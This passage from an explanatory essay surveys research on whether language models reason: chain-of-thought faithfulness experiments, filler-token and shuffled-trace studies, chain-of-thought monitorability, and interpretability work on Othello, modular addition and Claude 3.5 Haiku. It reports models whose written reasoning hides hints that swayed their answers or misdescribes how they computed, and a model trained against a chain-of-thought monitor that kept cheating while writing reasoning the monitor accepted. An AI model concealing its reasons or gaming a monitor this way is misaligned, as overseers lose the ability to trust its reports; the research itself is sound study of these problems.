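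Another problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds in a finite time, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a smooth flow can do this when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

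It is less clear how much of the idea was new. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool couldn't have influenced the model. The dispute doesn't affect the proof's correctness, but it shows that contamination can be a concern even for an unsolved problem, because an idea might reach a system through its users or developers before anyone publishes it.

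These successes are part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. A system can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many cases, but counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade.

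Pattern matching can't account for all of this. The systems surely drew on familiar techniques, as mathematicians do, but they had to combine those techniques into arguments that no text contained. Not every success needed thousands of agents. Quanta Magazine mentions a famous open problem that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved in one attempt in May 2026.

But the models behind these results were trained on checkable answers as well as on next-token prediction and human rankings. Some of the systems could also run many attempts in parallel and discard those that failed a check. The proofs are therefore evidence of what these methods can do together, and we can't tell from them how well prediction and rankings would have worked alone.

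## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Reading a reasoning model's chain of thought as its reasons for the answer assumes both that writing out steps makes answers more accurate and that the written steps led to the answer. Either claim could be true without the other. Extra text might improve accuracy regardless of what it says, and a model might write a sound derivation of an answer it would have given anyway.

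### Why writing steps can help

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can combine information from many earlier tokens at once, but it can use only what the layers below have computed. If a calculation takes ten steps and each needs the previous result, the network needs enough layers to do all ten in order. A longer prompt lets the network do more steps in parallel, but doesn't add layers.

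Writing a token gets around this limit. The token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the bottom layer can use a result that took all the layers to compute.

Suppose a small network has three layers, and each layer can do one operation, either multiplying two digits and adding a carry or adding up one column. If it answers 47 × 86 directly, it has to write the first digit of 4,042 before the others. By the school method, that 4 depends on a carry from the hundreds column, which depends on a carry from the tens column, which depends on the partial product 282. Computing 282 takes two operations and adding the three columns takes three more, so the network needs five operations in a row but has only three layers. If it writes out the partial products first, only the three column additions remain, and these fit in its three layers.

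| Line the model writes | Operations that must happen in order |
|---|---|
| 47 × 6 = 282 | 7 × 6 = 42, then 4 × 6 + 4 = 28 |
| 47 × 80 = 3,760 | 7 × 8 = 56, then 4 × 8 + 5 = 37 |
| 282 + 3,760 = 4,042 | 8 + 6 = 14, then 2 + 7 + 1 = 10, then 3 + 1 = 4 |

No line needs more than three operations in a row, so three layers are enough.

Real models probably face a limit on other problems, though not this exact one, because they have dozens of layers and multiplication can be done with much less waiting for carries. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of a fixed depth can handle. Under standard but unproved assumptions, the class excludes following a simple machine through a long list of instructions and deciding whether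 a path of arrows leads from one point to another.

They then worked out how much written steps add to what a transformer can solve, given an input of $n$ tokens. About $\log n$ steps (ten, for an input of 1,000 tokens) add little, and they found no concrete problem where so few would help. With about $n$ steps, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of $n$, it can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, the transformer writes down one step of a computer's work per token and looks back to find what it last stored in each place. Feng and colleagues (2023) had already shown that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a particular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one.

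These proofs assume an idealised network with hand-picked parameters, so they don't show that training would find those parameters. The number of steps can also be impractically large. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for the path problem takes about $n^2$ steps, or a million tokens for an input of 1,000. But the predicted difference appears in trained networks. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), transformers without written steps needed many layers to solve three tasks of this sort, or couldn't solve them at all.

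### What happens when someone changes the steps

A model might not use its written steps even if it could. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter chat model trained by RLHF. They cut its chain of thought short and asked for an answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, it calculated 6%. Since 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%.

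The table shows results for five of the eight tests. The last two columns give roughly how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the points where the researchers intervened.

| Test | Correct without steps | Correct with steps | Changed by cutting steps | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
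| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 88% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

In algebra, writing out the steps made answers more accurate, and changing the steps often changed the answer. In easy science, the model could already answer correctly without the steps, so they made little difference. On the logic exam, the steps often changed the answer but rarely improved it, so a model can depend on its written reasoning without benefiting from it.

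An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one, because the model may have ignored the inserted mistake or may have corrected it in later steps, as a careful reasoner would. Rewording the steps made little difference to accuracy, so the model wasn't relying on their exact phrasing.

### Hints that the model doesn't mention

Other experiments add a hint to the prompt instead of changing the reasoning steps. Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased the worked examples, for instance by making (A) the right answer every time. The models they tested favoured the hinted answer but wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

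Chen and colleagues repeated the test on newer models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed the model's answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that the rate was often below 20%, though much higher in some settings. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives DeepSeek-R1's rate as 39%.

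The result also depends on which text the researchers read. *Lie to Me* reports that the open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in none of its final answers. Step-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged them in 97.8% of their chains of thought, but in only 3.0% and 5.3% of their final answers, respectively. These models acknowledged hints in their chains of thought much more often than the models in the 2025 experiments did, but the questions, the hints and the method of judging acknowledgements were also different.

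When a model's written reasoning leaves out a hint that influenced its answer, the reasoning is an incomplete account of why the model gave that answer, but the written steps may still have had an effect. Suppose a user asks whether 8,633 is prime and adds that a professor thinks it is. The model writes that 8,633 isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13, and concludes that it is prime. Each division is correct, and the model may well have drawn its conclusion from them. But without the hint, it might have kept testing larger primes and found that 8,633 is divisible by 89.

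*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer even if it doesn't mention the hint. Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer, since the model might reach its answer independently and only then compare it with the hint.

*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a more informative test. Researchers restart the model many times from different points in a chain of thought influenced by a hint, to see where its answers begin to favour the hinted option. The shift should be sudden if the hint caused one glaring error, and gradual if it slightly biased many sentences, as when a model ends a search a little too early.

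### Dots in place of steps

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether the words in a chain of thought matter by replacing them with a row of dots. They gave a small transformer a list of short digit strings and asked whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. With twelve three-digit strings, a model trained to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, which is close to chance, but with dots before the answer it was right every time.

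A dot carries no information, but it gives the network another position to calculate in. At each dot, the network can add a different pair of strings in one layer and check in the next whether some third string completes the sum. It can do this at all the dots in parallel. Dots can't carry a finished result back to the bottom layer, because the next token is a dot whatever the network has computed. They help with problems that split into independent parts, and in theory they leave the model inside TC⁰.

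The model also had difficulty learning to use the dots. Training on dots alone gave no improvement. Training on a mixture of dots and written solutions worked if the written solutions listed the pair sums independently. The mixture failed in eight of nine runs when each written step depended on earlier ones, as steps in human reasoning usually do.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that putting dots between the question and the answer didn't help their large chat model, but some newer models do benefit without special training. When Brauer and colleagues inserted dots or a counting sequence, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24% when it had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

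Brauer and colleagues also looked inside DeepSeek V3 for the intermediate values of the equations. With dots, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So the dots seem to give the model more positions for its ordinary single pass, rather than working as a hidden version of the written steps.

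### Training on the wrong steps

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and trained models on steps that belong to other problems. They used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and a standard search algorithm that records every square it considers. A program can check this record line by line, unlike ordinary prose. They trained small transformers from scratch to write the record and then a path through the maze. For some models, they shuffled the training data so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with the record of a different maze.

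On one type of maze, a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new examples. Adding the correct records to the training data raised this to 79.9%, and adding the shuffled ones raised it to 83.3%. On cave-like mazes, the model trained on correct records solved 56.2% and the one trained on shuffled records solved 89.1%. The models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were solving, so their success can't have come from the records' apparent meaning.

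They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. The cave model trained on correct records improved from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths that had a fully valid record fell from 81% to 43%. For the model trained on the other type of maze, that share stayed near 98%, so reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken the link between steps and answer.

One mistake makes the whole record count as invalid, as with the Tower of Hanoi, so an invalid record may still be mostly right, and the model may still be using it. This does not explain the success of the shuffled records. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because accuracy fell when they shuffled a small part of the data and recovered when they shuffled most of it.

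The maze results show that better accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses the meaning of its steps. They are weaker evidence about chat models, which learn from a lot of text where the steps are relevant to the answer. The team got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3 8B, on the same kinds of record, but they were still training it to write irrelevant steps. In the algebra problems, where nobody had trained the model to write irrelevant steps, one wrong number in the working often changed the answer.

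*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects to treating intermediate tokens as thoughts and their number as a measure of effort. Valmeekam and colleagues found that their models produced more of these tokens for harder mazes of the type used in training, but found no such relationship on cave mazes. The cave result is weaker evidence against length as a measure of effort than it seems, because the model solved none of the cave mazes, so its output there shows how it behaves when it fails.

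### How difficulty may reconcile these results

Much of the disagreement disappears if written steps matter most when the model can't reach the answer without them. A model that has memorised that 91 is 7 × 13 can factor it without writing any steps. Factoring 8,633 by trial division means testing up to 24 primes, but no division depends on the result of another. In principle, a model could do them all in parallel while writing only a row of dots, so the wording of any written steps might matter little.

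But if a problem has fifty instructions, each of which changes the result of the one before, memory and extra positions won't be enough for a network with too few layers. It has to write down some of the intermediate results, and a mistake in one of them should then make the answer wrong. Pfau and colleagues' dots helped with a problem whose parts can be worked out side by side. Lanham and colleagues' interventions had the most effect in algebra, where the model did worst without written steps.

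Difficulty in this sense depends on the model as well as the problem. Lanham and colleagues found that in most of their tests, larger models' answers depended less on the written steps. Answers to addition problems also depended less on the steps when the problems were easier. The logic exam fits this account less well, because the steps changed many answers without improving accuracy. Being unsure of the answer may be enough to make a model follow its own text, even when the text doesn't help.

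### Reasoning without written steps

If more capable models need fewer written steps, they should get better at answering without any as next-token training improves. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports this pattern in base models, where those with lower perplexity reasoned better without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity and this ability are strongly correlated, including after later training.

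The training objective gives a reason to expect this, because log loss scores the model's prediction after a single pass through the layers. Any inference that the network can complete within that pass lowers the loss if it improves the prediction. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, by contrast, lets the model write thousands of tokens before it receives a score. The correlation alone doesn't prove that better prediction causes the improvement, because models with lower perplexity usually also differ in size and design.

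OpenAI found that some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps. A looped transformer does more serial computation by running the same layers several times before it writes a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a network can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, using as many loops as the chain has steps. draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

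A correct answer with no visible working is poor evidence that a model matched a pattern, because the model may have computed the intermediate results without writing them down.

### When the explanation itself earns reward

Training on preference rankings can make a model's explanation differ from its computation, because raters see only the text. Suppose a model simply remembers that 91 is 7 × 13. It could write "I recall that 91 = 7 × 13", or "I tried 2, 3 and 5, and then 7 worked." Both give the right answer, but raters prefer the second 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward 0.5 higher. At β = 0.25, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the second version by $e^2$, or 7.4. If the reference model wrote each version half the time, the trained model writes the second 88% of the time, though it may still be answering from memory.

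Rewarding only correct answers doesn't favour written reasoning for looking impressive, but it also doesn't penalise useless or false steps, as the cave mazes showed.

Several measurements help show how far rewarding appearance separates the written reasoning from the process that produces the answer, though none isolates the effect of human rankings on a chain of thought. Wen and colleagues found that training for approval made arguments more persuasive but left their conclusions about as likely to be wrong. They measured whether the answers were right, not whether the arguments had produced them. *Lie to Me* found a gap between chains of thought and final answers, as one would expect if training rewards how the final answer looks, but the gap could have other causes.

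In the closest test, Baker and colleagues (2025) used an automatic monitor instead of human raters. They trained a model against this monitor, which checked the model's chain of thought for signs of cheating. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, strong training of this kind could produce a model that still cheated but wrote reasoning that the monitor accepted.

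## What computation goes on inside the network?

A model can write sound reasoning steps that it doesn't use to reach its answer, and it can compute intermediate results without writing them down. To find out whether it did either, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, the activations change with every prompt.

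### Reading a value and changing it

Suppose a model is given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and researchers want to know whether it has computed that the state is Texas. They can run the model on prompts about many cities, record its activations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the state from those activations. If the probe predicts the right state for cities it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the state in some form.

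The network may not use a value that a probe finds. The value could be a by-product that no later layer uses, or a powerful probe could be computing it from other information. Researchers can apply the same probe to an untrained network to check for the second problem, but this doesn't test for the first. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) add in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that the information a probe finds may be only a small part of what the activations encode.

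To test whether the network uses a value, researchers change the activations partway through the calculation and let the network finish. If they replace the activity for Texas with the activity for California and the model answers "Sacramento", the answer depends on that activity. A probe can't show this because it only reads the activations.

Interventions can also be misleading. A crude edit may damage the network and change the answer for reasons unrelated to Texas, so experiments are most convincing when researchers predict a specific new answer. If the answer stays the same, the network may have computed it another way.

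### A board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. The lists named only the squares played and included no information about the board, the disc colours or the rules.

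Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, and its top prediction for the next move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. When tested on those games, this copy made illegal predictions about 0.02% of the time.

A probe could read the board from the trained model's activations with an error rate of 1.7% per square, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. The team then edited the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, and compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The predictions contained about 0.1 errors on average, compared with 2.7 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game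 can produce, so the model can't have been relying on a memorised game that contained the position.

This is strong evidence that training on prediction alone can lead a network to compute and use a description of something its text never mentions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that the description was simpler than it had seemed. Earlier researchers had tried to read from the network's activations whether each disc was black or white, and needed a second, small neural network to do it. But the model represents which discs belong to the player about to move, and a weighted sum of those activations is enough to read that.

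### Adding around a circle

The Othello experiments show what the model computes, but not how. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), works out the procedure for a simpler task. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition with a modulus of 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 91 + 40 is 131, so the answer is 18. Training used 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, and the network learned to give the right answer for every pair.

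It does this by representing numbers as positions on a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $n$ sits at $kn/113$ of a full turn. For $k = 14$, 91 sits at 99° and 40 at 344°. Adding the angles gives 443°, which is the same position as 83°, where 18 sits. Because a full turn returns to the same position, adding the angles gives the position of the remainder after division by 113.

The network has no operation for adding angles, but it can multiply and add. It stores the sine and cosine of each number's angle and combines them using a standard identity, where $w = 2\pi k/113$:

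$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is at the same point on the circle as $a+b$.

One circle isn't enough, since at frequency 14 the wrong answer, 26, lies only about 3° from the correct answer, 18. The network in the paper used five frequencies and added the scores. With equal weights, the scores for three candidates are as follows.

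| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 19 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 26 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The researchers confirmed this account by deleting frequencies. Deleting any one of the five made the predictions much worse, while deleting all the others together made them slightly better.

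Before it used this procedure, the network memorised the training pairs and failed on the rest. It began to answer new pairs correctly only much later, when its log loss on the training pairs was already so small that the loss alone would have changed the parameters little. Weight decay, a routine addition to training that keeps shrinking the parameters, drove the switch. The circular procedure needs smaller parameters than a memorised table does, and without weight decay the network in this experiment never made the switch. The objective alone therefore doesn't fully explain the result, although developers of large models also use weight decay.

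The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings like these count against the view that language models rely solely on superficial statistics. Their argument is hard to disagree with here, because the network passes the check on new content for 70% of the possible sums, and its answers depend on intermediate results that anyone can write down.

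### Planning before the first written step

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to ordinary reasoning in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*. They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on computer-generated word problems with written solutions. A problem might give, in jumbled order, the number of rooms in a school, desks in each room, chairs at each desk and windows in each room, then ask how many chairs the school has. The solver has to work out which quantities are needed, leaving out the windows, and compute each one before it is used.

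The model solved about 99% of new problems whose solution structures the researchers had kept out of the training data. It also solved most problems that needed more operations than any problem it had trained on. Its solutions rarely included an unnecessary step.

That last result suggests planning, because someone who writes the first step without looking ahead will often compute something useless, such as the number of windows. Probes of the model's activations supported this, because they identified which quantities the answer required with about 99% accuracy before the model wrote the first word of its solution. Quantities several links away from the question became readable only in later layers, which is expected if the network traces the chain backwards from the question. Deep, narrow models also did better than shallow, wide ones, which is consistent with this backward tracing.

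Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed at the same kind of backward search on star-shaped graphs. The word problems may be easier to learn from because some are very short and so provide the easier steps that Frydenlund found missing from the star task.

Ye and colleagues read the model's activations but didn't change them, so their evidence that the model uses its plan is correlational. The best of that evidence comes from the model's mistakes. When it wrote an unnecessary step, the probes had often marked the quantity in that step as necessary before the solution began. A faulty plan would produce this pattern, but another process could also cause both the probes' wrong reading and the unnecessary step.

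### Inside a commercial chat model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in public use. A single neuron in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute network with about 30 million units, called features. Most features stay inactive on any given prompt, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They traced which features affected which others, then tested the resulting diagram by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

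In the prompt about Dallas, the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model output "Sacramento". Substituting features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and substituting those for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". An association between the words "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain these outputs, because the prompt contained "Dallas" in every case.

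The diagram also had a weaker connection from Dallas to Austin that did not go through Texas. So the model was partly working out the answer and partly recalling it in the same pass.

The model can also choose a word well before writing it. Asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" were active before the model began that line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted features for another word, the model wrote a sensible line ending in that word in about 70% of the poems tested. Although next-token training scores one token at a time, choosing the ending early improves the prediction of the words leading up to it.

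The model also used parallel routes for addition. For 36 + 59, one route estimated the answer at around 92. Another had features for pairs of last digits, and the one for 6 and 9 favoured answers ending in 5. Only 95 fitted both. The digit-pair features also worked in other settings, including tables of measurements and citations where a volume's year followed from its number. Predicting the next number in those texts requires addition, even though they contain no explicit addition problem.

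When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The network hadn't used this school method. Like a chain of thought that leaves out a hint, the explanation doesn't show how the model reached its answer. The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add by getting better at predicting sums, and reducing the log loss doesn't require its explanation to match its method.

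### Arithmetic from narrow rules

The digit-pair features look more like entries in a table than a general procedure for adding. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models generally do arithmetic this way. They studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =", which the models had to answer immediately.

A small share of the neurons accounted for most of the computation, and most of these neurons followed simple rules. One might respond whenever the answer is between 150 and 180 and raise the probability of every number in that range. Others responded when a number left a particular remainder after division, or when both numbers in the problem were the same. The neurons together raised the probability of the correct answer above that of other numbers, though no single neuron computed it. When the researchers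 switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem, accuracy on it fell far more than when they switched off others. They also examined saved versions of one model from throughout its training and found that such rules produced most of its correct answers from early on, and that a general algorithm never replaced them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that models of similar size, including Llama 3.1 8B, place numbers on circles and add them much as Nanda and colleagues' network does. The two accounts overlap, because a number's position on a circle with ten places gives its last digit, so a neuron that responds to that position follows a rule about last digits. They differ on whether a shared procedure produces these positions or the model has learned many separate associations.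 A network could do some of each.

Even the Othello model may work largely by narrow rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a LessWrong post by jylin04 and colleagues, describes neurons that respond to specific arrangements, such as a disc just played on one particular square with discs on two particular neighbours. The board is a general description of the game, but the network seems to keep it up to date with many such neurons, each covering a special case, instead of one routine for flipping lines.

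### How narrow rules can act like a general one

A collection of narrow rules can behave exactly like a general rule over a wide range. Consider adding two numbers from 0 to 99, which gives 10,000 possible sums. Suppose a network has two kinds of rule:

- **Size.** If the first number is between 35 and 39 and the second is between 55 and 59, the sum is between 90 and 98. Dividing the numbers from 0 to 99 into 20 groups of five requires 20 × 20 = 400 rules like this.
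- **Last digit.** If the numbers end in 6 and 9, the sum ends in 5. This requires 10 × 10 = 100 rules.

Each size rule leaves nine consecutive candidates, no two of which share a last digit, so a size rule and a last-digit rule together always leave exactly one answer. For 36 + 59, the answer must be between 90 and 98 and end in 5, so it is 95. These 500 rules give the right answer to all 10,000 sums, although none of them is a procedure for adding. A network could in principle learn them from as few as 400 well-chosen examples and then solve the other 9,600 sums.

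Such a network would pass the check on new content for every sum in this range. It would also pass the check on intermediate results, because changing the last-digit value would change the answer in a predictable way. But it could not add 136 + 259, because none of its rules covers numbers that large. A person who knows the school method can apply it to larger numbers. Within the range, you could not distinguish the network from that person by their answers alone.

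The errors would look different, however. If one size rule were weak, the network would tend to give answers that were off by about ten but had the right last digit. If the last-digit rule were weak, its answers would be nearly right but end in the wrong digit. This may partly explain why models can be reliable on most of a task and then fail on a version that looks no harder.

### Do the parts combine in a systematic way?

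Studdiford and Lupyan traced models' human-like answers mainly to content-sensitive attention heads. They allow that such mechanisms might also produce behaviour that doesn't depend on content, citing Zhang and McCoy's *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026). That paper supports a narrower point about how networks store the parts of a sentence, and it argues against one version of the idea.

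If a network represented a sentence by adding up vectors (lists of numbers) for its words, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" would have the same representation. It could avoid this by storing a separate vector for every pairing of word and position, such as "dogs as subject". Zhang and McCoy consider this unlikely because it would require an impractically large number of vectors and wouldn't capture what "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object" have in common.

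Instead, they propose that the network has one vector for each word and one for each position, and multiplies them together. Let "dogs" be (2, 1) and "cats" be (1, 3), and let the subject and object positions be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying every number in a word's vector by every number in its position's vector gives a small grid, and adding the grids gives the sentence (leaving out the verb):

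$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column now holds the subject and the second the object. Swapping the words swaps the columns, so the two sentences have different grids. Multiplying the grid by the subject's vector recovers (2, 1), the vector for "dogs". Each grid is tied to specific content, but the network builds all of them in the same way from reusable parts.

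To test this, Zhang and McCoy fitted such a formula to the activations of three open language models as they read sentences like "the actor will see the chef". The formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation. They also used it to edit the activations. After "the actor will see the student", a model should complete "the student will be seen by the" with "actor". Adding the formula's predicted difference between "actor" and "linguist" had almost exactly the same effect on the answer as copying the activations from a sentence about a linguist.

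McCoy and colleagues applied a similar method to seven open models on problems in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They could edit a model's activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. On GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, edits like this produced the intended behaviour about 90% of the time. The formula also worked for pairings of word and role that the researchers left out when fitting it, which it couldn't do if the model stored each pairing separately. For instance, it could predict the activations for sentences with "scientist" as the subject after being fitted only to sentences with the word in other roles.

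A system of exact symbols would respond correctly to every edit, but the networks fail on 10% of them. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the networks only approximate symbols. In one test, they trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the activations at its full stop. The decoder was right 71% of the time with GPT-OSS's own activations and 96% of the time with the formula's cleaner version of them. Since it had learned from the model's own activations, it must have found the structure there, in a noisy form.

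In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compares this structure to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a picture only from a distance. The report doesn't name the study, but it mentions symbolic structure, which suggests the study is this work on seven models and not the paper that Studdiford and Lupyan cite.

These results show more about how networks represent a problem than about how they compute with it. Systematic representations also don't guarantee systematic behaviour. McCoy and colleagues point to experiments by Kim and Linzen (2020), in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it was the object. A network may build systematic representations only for the combinations it has trained on.

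*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence about the computation itself. It studied how Llama 3 70B continues patterns of arbitrary words, such as a first word, a second word, then the first again. Attention heads in early layers mark each word by its role in the pattern, regardless of what the word is. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and later heads retrieve the word that fills it. This is close to what people usually mean by applying a rule, though the pattern has only three positions.

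### Good predictions without a coherent map

Other networks predict well without learning the structure behind their data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always chose legal next turns and could usually find a route between two intersections. A probe could identify the current intersection from the activations about 90% of the time.

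Legal moves are an easy test of whether a model has a map, though by the usual standards these models appear to have one. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into seven columns, a column picked at random is nearly always legal because columns seldom fill up. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection, provided the destination is the same, and it should tell apart routes that lead to different intersections. Their models often failed this test.

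When the researchers reconstructed the map that the models' routes implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some passing over other streets. These errors made navigation less reliable when routes changed. One model, trained on the shortest routes, completed nearly every journey under normal conditions but only about two-thirds when the researchers forced a detour at about 1% of turns.

The training data made a large difference. A model trained on random routes through the city handled detours far better. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games passed most of the strict tests, while one trained on championship games did not. Skilled players and taxi drivers cover only a small part of the possible games and routes, and a model can predict them well without knowing the rest, because log loss doesn't penalise errors about positions or streets that never appear in the data.

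Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model's predicted forces didn't follow this law. The formula that best fitted them was strange, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The team also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro some of the forces in a prompt and asked for the rest. These models didn't recover Newton's law either, although all three could surely have stated it.

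Predicting an orbit doesn't require a law of force, which makes the failure to find one less surprising. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A network that learns to continue ellipses will have a very low loss even if it doesn't represent force. In Othello with random moves, by contrast, the legal moves depend on the whole board, so a model has to keep track of it. Training on prediction seems to produce internal structure to the extent that it helps predict the training data, and that structure doesn't have to match the one a scientist would choose.

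### From small networks to frontier models

Experiments on small networks show what training can produce, but not what it has produced in a model thousands of times larger. Even for modular addition, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that changing the network's design could lead it to learn a different procedure, also based on circles. These tasks also have a small, fixed set of possible problems. Nanda and colleagues' network trained on nearly a third of the problems in its task, but no collection of text covers anything like that share of possible arguments.

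The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids this problem but has another. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. These may be the prompts where the model's computation is unusually tidy. The diagrams also leave out how attention decides which earlier tokens to use, which can be an important part of the computation.

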